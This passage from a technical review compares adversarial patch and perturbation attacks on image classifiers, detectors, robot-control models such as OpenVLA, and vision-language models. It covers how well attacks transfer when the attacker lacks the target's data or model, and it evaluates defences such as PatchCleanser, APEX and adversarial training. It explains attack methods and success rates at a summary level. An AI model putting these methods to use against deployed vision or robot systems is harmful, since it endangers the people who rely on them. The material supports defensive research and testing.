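| Comics | 94.2% | 58.2% | 99.8% | 88.9% |

With ResNet-152 as the target, the data gap was 1.0 point for paintings and 4.8 for comics. The model gap was 46.4 points when the attacker had ImageNet pictures but only VGG-16 as a surrogate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, the model gap was only 4.4 points. One network can therefore be a good surrogate for another even if the reverse is not true.

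The last two columns also show why a test on a known model can make a proxy look better than it is. Using paintings weakened the attack by 0.2 points when the attacker had VGG-16, and by 8.5 points when the attacker had to use ResNet-152 instead. Several patch experiments show the same ceiling effect. But a proxy doesn't always do worse when the attack is weaker. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, comics worked better against ResNet-152 than ImageNet pictures did.

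### A surrogate that had only seen X-rays

In a harder test, Naseer and colleagues still targeted ImageNet classifiers, but their surrogate was ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained generators on paintings, comics and about 10,000 X-rays, with the same limit of 10.

| Generator trained on | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
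| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |

On VGG-19, all three generators clearly beat random noise. On the other two networks, the generator trained on X-rays beat noise by less than four percentage points. Naseer and colleagues mention success rates of about 88% for X-rays, but that figure is for VGG-19 with a perturbation limit of 32, where random noise reached 61%.

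With ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet, as the surrogate, perturbations made with paintings and comics fooled VGG-19 85.9% and 88.8% of the time. Replacing ResNet-152 with ChexNet lowered both rates by about 40 points, with the same pictures. The surrogate's training seems to matter more than its architecture, because ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet its perturbations worked worst on the DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet.

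The pictures also mattered. With ChexNet as the surrogate in both cases, X-rays did 8 to 12 points worse than comics, even though ChexNet had been trained on X-rays. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. There were also a fifth as many X-rays as comics, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of data.

### Middle layers carry further

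An attacker is more likely to have an ImageNet classifier and want to fool a more specialised one. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained generators using only ImageNet pictures and classifiers, then attacked classifiers for seven other datasets. Three of these datasets cover kinds of birds, cars and aircraft, and the other four contain smaller pictures, such as the house numbers in SVHN.

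The loss lowers the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for the clean and altered pictures at a middle layer of the network. The table gives the accuracy that remained when DenseNet-169 was the surrogate. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three target networks.

| Target dataset | No attack | Naseer and colleagues' method | Middle-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
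| Birds | 86.9% | 57.0% | 30.1% |
| Cars | 93.6% | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 61.2% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 93.8% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR100 | 74.3% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| STL10 | 77.6% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 88.8% | 86.1% |

On birds, cars and aircraft, the middle-layer loss did at least about twice as much damage as the older method. On the small pictures it had no consistent advantage. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest this is because classifiers for small pictures rescale pixel values differently from ImageNet classifiers, and because pictures of 32 × 32 pixels produce much coarser features. Randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the training pictures lowered accuracy on SVHN further, to 81.5%.

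They also compared layers and found that the best choice depended on what the attacker lacked. Shallow and middle layers worked best on other datasets, and deep layers on other networks trained on ImageNet. Shallow layers respond to edges and textures, which appear in most pictures, while deep layers respond to the particular classes a network has learned.

This fits the results for the optimal-transport patch, where a single late layer worked better than a single earlier one in tests that stayed within ImageNet. An attacker who lacks both the target's model and its data may therefore do better with a middle layer, though nobody seems to have run this comparison with patches.

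In most of these experiments, the generator learned from 1.2 million pictures, but Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained one on 5,794 pictures of birds, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. This generator lowered the accuracy of two car classifiers from 93.2% to 68.3%, slightly more than a generator trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 did. It was much weaker on CIFAR10, leaving accuracy at 82.6%, while the ImageNet generators left it between 57% and 72%. The bird and car datasets have pictures of the same size, and the researchers trained the classifiers for both in the same way, which may have mattered more than what the pictures showed.

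Using several surrogates also helped more here than it did with the optimal-transport patch. One of the bird classifiers kept an accuracy of 53.0% when VGG-16 was the only surrogate, but only 29.2% with four surrogates of three different designs.

### Choosing the wrong answer on an unknown dataset

A further problem for targeted attacks on an unknown dataset is that the surrogate may have no class for the answer the attacker wants. Gonçalves and colleagues avoid this by giving their generator a picture of the desired class instead of a label. The generator alters the input picture so that its middle-layer features resemble those of the desired-class picture. This requires neither the name of the class nor a surrogate that can recognise it.

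The success rates of 4.8% to 21.1% on birds, aircraft and cars are well above chance, since these datasets have 100 to 200 classes. On datasets with ten classes, an attack that sent pictures to arbitrary classes would succeed about 10% of the time. The same method reached 9.0% to 13.1% on CIFAR10 and 5.8% to 6.7% on STL10, depending on the surrogate, so it hardly controlled the predicted class. It was clearly better than chance only on SVHN, where it reached 15.7% to 19.3%.

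The same attack was tested within ImageNet, on 800 classes left out of the generator's training. It succeeded 63.3% of the time with ResNet-50 as both surrogate and target. On other ImageNet classifiers, success ranged from 56.9% for ResNet-152 to 7.0% for Inception-v3. So an unlucky choice of surrogate could remove most of the effect even when the dataset stays the same.

The attacker still needs at least one picture of the desired class, which may be hard to get for a private dataset. The perturbations were also stronger than those in the other generator studies, with a limit of 16 instead of 10.

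### Patches for robots

Patches have transferred better between robot-control models, many of which descend from the same public model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made patches on two versions of OpenVLA-7B. One was trained on BridgeData V2, the collection of real robot recordings, and they used those recordings to make its patch. The other was fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks in the LIBERO simulator, and they used LIBERO pictures to make its patch.

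The targets were versions of OpenVLA-oft, which other researchers had built from OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning method. One was trained on all four LIBERO task sets, and four others were trained on one set each. The patch's loss is mainly a feature loss, with added terms that draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch resemble instructions such as "pick up" or "left". The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks.

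| Patch | One model for all tasks | Four separate models, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25% | 97.00% |
| Best older patch, made on LIBERO | 41.25% | 60.75% |
| Lu and colleagues' patch, made on LIBERO | 5.75% | 43.50% |
| Best older patch, made on BridgeData V2 | 65.00% | 84.50% |
| Lu and colleagues' patch, made on BridgeData V2 | 40.25% | 61.50% |

The researchers call the BridgeData results "physical" because of the patch's source, but the robots still performed LIBERO tasks. The experiments have no control with random noise, even though such noise did a lot of damage in Pang and colleagues' experiments. However, Lu and colleagues placed their patches where they would not hide any objects, and one of the older patches left the success rate at 91.25%, so covering that part of the picture can account for only a few points of the drop in success.

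The patch made on BridgeData V2 kept 63% of the LIBERO patch's effect on the joint model and 66% on the separate ones. This loss combines the effects of changing the pictures and changing the surrogate. When Pang and colleagues changed only the pictures, a patch made on BridgeData V2 worked about as well as one made on LIBERO. This suggests much of the loss here comes from the surrogate, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks.

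The results for the separate models support the same conclusion. The LIBERO patch came from a surrogate fine-tuned for the long tasks, and it cut the success rate of the target model for those tasks from 94% to 3%. The target models for the other three task sets still succeeded 43% to 66% of the time. Four of the six older patches also reduced the long-task model's success rate to 3% or 4%, so even a less advanced patch may be enough when the surrogate and target have learned the same tasks.

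Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the transfer. Suppose that the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix A. If the patch changes the surrogate's features by Δz and the target's by Δg, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch or shrink a vector, and ε limits the change in the part of the target's features that A doesn't capture. If σ_min(A) is 0.5 and ε is 1, a patch that changes the surrogate's features by 10 must change the target's by at least 4. On real pictures, a linear function of the surrogate's features explained about 65% of the variation in the target's.

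The guarantee is weaker than it looks. If A shrinks even one direction to almost nothing, σ_min is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The 65% doesn't rule this out because it is an average over all directions, and Lu and colleagues themselves describe the shared part as low-dimensional. A large change in features also doesn't necessarily cause a wrong movement.

However, the feature loss seems to account for most of the attack's effect. Without it, the four separate models succeeded 85.75% of the time against the BridgeData patch, compared with 61.50% under the full attack. Removing either the attention term or the instruction term changed the result by two percentage points or less. With 400 trials, differences that small may be due to chance.

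These patches survived a full round of fine-tuning, whereas the Darknet-19 patch's effect faded within 600 steps. Fine-tuning turned Darknet-19 from a classifier into a detector, but OpenVLA-oft still moves a robot arm in response to instructions, as OpenVLA did, so its features may have changed less. Developers can't assume that fine-tuning a public model protects them from patches made on the original.

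*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) gives a more concrete explanation. It examines one of the older attacks, which is designed only to make the robot's movements as wrong as possible. The resulting patch produced robot-like features at its own location, and the features of the real robot became much weaker. Lu and colleagues had noticed that patches from the same attack look like a robot's gripper. They took this as a sign of overfitting, but the resemblance could also help a patch work on new tasks, because the robot is in the picture whatever the task.

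A target is harder to attack when it was built from a different base model than the surrogate. Lu and colleagues report that their method still strengthened the attack on π0, which has a different backbone, training data and training method, and they describe this as the most challenging case. Attackers who can query the target can use its predicted movements to improve the patch, as in the black-box attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They then don't need a surrogate, but an outsider may not have this access.

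### Other models that combine pictures and text

Recent work on vision-language models sometimes tests the data gap and the model gap separately. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a universal patch for LLaVA on one dataset and tried it on two others, still with LLaVA. In a second test, it kept one dataset and tried patches on three models other than the one they were made for. It reports strong performance in both tests. This is the right design for separating the gaps, but measuring the data gap would also require patches made on each test dataset.

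*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a whole-image attack for someone who has neither the target model nor its data and doesn't know the task. The attacker uses a surrogate model and a surrogate dataset of captioned pictures. The attack combines one fixed perturbation for all pictures with a replacement word for the text, so its success depends on more than the pictures.

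An attacker can also query the target instead of using a surrogate, but making one pattern for all pictures is then much harder. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's final answers. It normally looks for the most sensitive regions of a single picture and places small patches there. When the researchers required the same patches for every picture, the attack needed more queries and succeeded less often, because the location of the sensitive regions varies from picture to picture. They chose the shared regions by averaging the effect over the whole test set, so the attack needed the target images but not the model's weights.

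## What the attacker cannot know, and what defenders can do

An attacker without target images can test a patch only on proxy images before using it. The target images may be easier or harder to attack, so the true success rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. Attackers who make many patches and keep the best one also tend to overestimate its success rate, because the highest score is partly luck.

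### Testing a patch blind

Suppose an attacker makes 20 patches whose true success rates on proxy images average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The attacker tests each patch on a different random set of 50 proxy images. The sampling error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6.9²), or about 8 points.

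The highest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best patch will seem to succeed on about 75% of proxy images. Only a quarter of its 15-point lead over the average patch is real, because the variance of the true success rates (4²) is a quarter of the variance of the measured rates (8²). Its true success rate on proxy images is therefore about 64%. If the target images are ten points harder to attack, it will succeed on about 54% of them.

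| Patches tried | Test images per patch | Best measured rate | Its true rate on proxy images | Its true rate on target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 75% | 64% | 54% |
| 200 | 50 | 82% | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 68% | 67% | 57% |

Trying ten times as many patches raises the best measured rate by seven points but the true rate by less than two. Testing each patch on 5,000 images removes nearly all of this overestimate. This is easy in software because proxy images are plentiful, but much harder with printed patches because every test requires a new photograph. However many proxy images the attacker uses, they cannot learn from them that the target images are ten points harder.

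In real experiments, results on proxy images have both overestimated and underestimated how well a patch works on other images. The cross-shaped palmprint patch made on Tongji did worse on IITD than on Tongji, while the INRIA patches in *BadPatch* did better on internet pictures than on INRIA. The ranking of patches seems to carry over better than their success rates. The four patches in *BadPatch* ranked in the same order by success rate on INRIA and COCO, as did the three INRIA patches that Cheng and colleagues compared by average precision. An attacker may therefore be able to use a proxy to pick a good patch without knowing how often it will work.

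### What a few target images would add

Even ten target images would expose a complete failure. If a patch fails on all ten, its true success rate is probably below 26%, because a patch with that rate would fail ten times in a row only 5% of the time. But ten images give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Five successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from 19% to 81%, and the attacker would need about 100 images to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

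The attacker could also make the patch from the target images. In *IPG*, reducing the sample for each patch from 550 COCO pictures to 250 lowered the average success rate against a COCO-trained detector only from 60.0% to 57.9%. This makes small samples look better than they are, because the program kept updating the same patch as it drew new samples, so later patches also benefited from earlier pictures. In a separate test on the same detector, random noise scored 52.5%, so the amount of data could make little difference.

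Queries to the target model add little for an attacker who has the weights and can run the model locally. An attacker without the weights can use queries to find out whether a patch transfers to the target model, but if the queries use proxy images, the result applies only to proxy images. A trial in front of the deployed camera would test the patch on both the target model and the camera's own images, though it could also alert the defender.

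### Does it help to keep the images secret?

If the model's weights are public and its target images are ordinary photographs, keeping those images secret offers little protection. Universal perturbations lost almost none of their effect when COCO replaced ImageNet, and carpet-bombing patches made on other datasets kept most of their effect on YOLOv2. Some target images are also hard to keep secret, because anyone can photograph a street covered by a surveillance camera.

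The case for secrecy is stronger in more specialised settings. An attack on one palmprint recogniser lost most of its success when it used the wrong dataset, although the model's weights may have changed too. Targeted attacks can also be more sensitive to the choice of proxy. For example, the perturbations aimed at "fig" mostly failed when they were made on Places365.

An attacker who has a camera's pictures gains an extra advantage if the camera always sees the same layout. In Fendley and colleagues' experiment, patches made for the least salient place did 12 points better there than patches made for random places. Keeping the pictures secret would deny the attacker that advantage. Secrecy can also matter more when the attacker doesn't know the model, because a weaker attack can lose less effectiveness to a poor proxy before it fails.

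Keeping the images secret can make an attack less effective and its result harder to predict, but the defender can't know which proxy an attacker will find. The most useful missing experiment would be to attack a known model for medical scans or factory images with patches made on everyday photographs. Until someone runs it, secrecy is a reasonable extra precaution but a poor reason to leave out other defences.

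### Masks that work against any patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. The proof covers every possible pattern, so it holds whether the attacker had the target images, a poor proxy or no images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a certified defence that works with any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that give one image several labels.

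The defender first chooses the largest patch to defend against, then lays out a grid of square masks so that any such patch fits completely under at least one of them. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of an ImageNet picture, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. The defence then has two rounds:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and record the classifier's 36 predictions. If they all agree, return that label.
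2. If they disagree, take each prediction that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second cover. If every prediction stays the same, return that label. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as "cat". At least one mask in the first round hides the whole patch, and the classifier again predicts "dog". Adding a second mask only hides more of the dog, so this prediction should stay "dog" in the second round. If a minority prediction from the first round is wrong, one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the prediction back to "dog".

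This reasoning holds only if the classifier recognises the dog under any two masks. To certify a clean test image, the defender runs the classifier on it with each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs. If all 666 labels are correct, no patch of the chosen size can defeat the defence on that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this test.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended model's. Certified accuracy was 59.0% for patches covering 3%, 46.1% for patches of 64 × 64 pixels (8%) and 20.5% for patches of 112 × 112 pixels (25%).

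The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker uses a larger patch, or more patches, than the defender assumed. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The defence took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. With the smallest set of masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

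*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for the same patch size, using only one round of masking. There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, the masks cover every possible patch location *k* times, and when predictions disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly *k* times. An attacker might be able to make a wrong label appear *k* times too, and the paper's theorems, which concern how many masks are needed to cover the patch, don't rule this out. Second, Xiang and colleagues added their second round because the defender can't reliably tell which prediction is correct after only one.

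Lyu and colleagues also say their method needs much less computation because the amount grows in proportion to the number of masks, but this is doubtful. By their own formula, the setting that gave the 75.5% result needs more than 1,000 masks per image, whereas *PatchCleanser* needs at most 666 masked predictions, and usually far fewer on a clean image.

### Certificates depend on the images too

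The proof holds for any patch, but the share of images that can be certified depends on what they show. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied *PatchCleanser* to German traffic signs. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so a 30 looks just like an 80. With the smaller of the two classifiers, *PatchCleanser* certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

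Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks over the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, while accuracy on clean images with the defence in place fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points respectively. Before this training, the defence had slightly lowered accuracy against actual patches, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the ResNet-50. Afterwards, the defended ResNet-50 reached 85.7% against these patches. Defenders need their own target images to discover such a problem, and certified accuracy measured on ImageNet would not have revealed it.

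Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test images whose labels the defender knows, so an operator can't use it to judge whether the answer for a new picture is safe. If that picture already contains a working patch, some masks hide it and others don't, so the predictions disagree and the picture fails the check. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines up to four masks, which lets the defence certify some pictures that already contain a patch. It reports a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched ImageNet pictures, for patches only 16 pixels wide.

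### Training on patches

Adversarial training adds patched pictures to a model's training data, so its protection depends on which patches the defender used. *IPG* retrained a YOLOv5 detector on a mixture of clean COCO pictures and pictures with 50 of its patches, then attacked the detector with new patches. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Attack | Original detector | Retrained detector |
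|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patches used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches | 62.1% | 58.8% |

The paper concludes that the training significantly improved the model's inherent robustness, but new patches recovered almost all of the lost success. The patches and the detector's training data all came from COCO, so a mismatch between datasets can't explain this.

It is also odd that the retrained detector's mAP was 75.5% on pictures with familiar patches but only 46.8% on clean pictures, since covering part of an object shouldn't make it easier to find. The detector may have learned that a familiar patch marks the position of an object, or the test may have included pictures it was trained on.

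In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made patches against YOLOv10, retrained the detector on them, made new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. Retraining worked better when it included the patches from all earlier rounds, but the detector still recovered only part of its performance. Patches from later rounds tended to do more damage than first-round patches, including to some of the 21 other detectors they tested. They conclude that adversarial training isn't enough by itself.

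Bayer and colleagues made their patches on INRIA but trained and tested the detectors on COCO, and they acknowledge that they didn't study the effect of this difference. If patches made on COCO would have been stronger, the detectors were trained against weaker patches than a well-informed attacker could make, and the reported robustness is too high. Testing a second set of patches made on COCO would show whether this is the case.

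### Finding and removing the patch

A defender can also look for signs of a patch in each picture. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, call their defence, APEX, "zero-shot" because it needs neither example patches nor retraining. They built it for object detectors, where, they note, certified defences cover only some attacks, such as hiding an object. It works in three stages:

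1. Run the detector with its confidence threshold lowered to 0.1, so that it also proposes boxes for objects a patch has almost hidden.
2. Inside each box, search for areas that have little statistically in common with their surroundings after blurring, or that have unusually abrupt edges. A segmentation model then traces their outlines.
3. Erase these areas and fill them in with an image-repair model, then run the detector on the repaired picture.

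This defence raised YOLOv3's mAP from 38.5% to 90.2% against AdvPatch, a common patch for hiding people, and from 15.7% to 76.8% against LAP, a patch designed to look natural. In a test with printed patches three metres from the camera, it cut the attack success rate from 23.4% to 1.9%.

APEX should respond similarly to patches made on proxy and target images, since it detects contrast between a patch and its surroundings. However, its first stage still depends on the dataset. At a threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 proposed boxes for 96.8% of the people in INRIA but only 80.9% of those in COCO, and APEX may not examine a patch on a person without a box.

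The researchers also designed three attacks to evade APEX, and report that these made it only slightly less effective. This result is encouraging, but unlike a certificate, it doesn't rule out a better attack. APEX performed poorly in very dark scenes and with patches shaped like the object the detector was looking for. It took between 6.9 and 9.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a self-driving car. Spreading the images across eight processors reduced the average to 1.2 seconds in one test.

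### What a fair test should include

A defender who has the target images can measure how well proxy patches work on them, which an outsider can only guess. This takes four scores from the same model on the same target images: without a patch, with a random patch, with patches made on public proxy images, and with patches made on the target's own data. The random patch shows how much harm comes from covering part of the image. The additional harm from the proxy patches is what optimisation can achieve without the target images. The difference between the proxy and target patches is the data gap, which measures how much protection keeping the target images secret provides against that proxy.

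Each condition needs several patches, and the pictures used to choose the best patch shouldn't be used to measure it. The test should cover several models and include patches made on surrogates as well as on the target model. If the system has a defence, some patches should be designed to defeat it. Saxena and colleagues' patches were designed to attack the undefended classifier, so the 85.7% accuracy may not hold against an attacker who plans for the masks.

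ImageNet-Patch is a quick, ready-made test for classifiers. It consists of the ten patches that Pintor and colleagues made for ten target classes, pasted into 5,000 ImageNet pictures with random shifts and rotations. A developer only has to run the model on the resulting 50,000 pictures. Pintor and colleagues tried it on 127 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Labelled as the target class |
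|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, used to make the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet18, used to make the patches | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| A model trained on far more pictures | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The test includes random patches as a control. With these, a model's accuracy followed almost directly from its accuracy on clean images. The relationship was looser with the optimised patches, so the test detects something beyond the effect of covering part of the picture.

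But a good score is weak evidence of safety. The three networks used to make the patches are all about ten years old or older, and a newer model may do well only because the patches don't transfer to it. Pintor and colleagues describe the test as a first, approximate check, to be followed by attacks on the model itself. The patches are also public, so a developer could train a model on them, and the results from *IPG* show that a model can learn to resist familiar patches but remain vulnerable to new ones.

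ImageNet-Patch can't measure the data gap either, because both the patches and the test pictures come from ImageNet. A company could adapt it by pasting the ten patches into its own private pictures and recording how often its model's answer changes. This test would imitate an outsider who has neither the company's images nor its model. To measure the effect of each disadvantage separately, the company would also have to make patches against its own model, one set on ImageNet pictures and another on its private ones.
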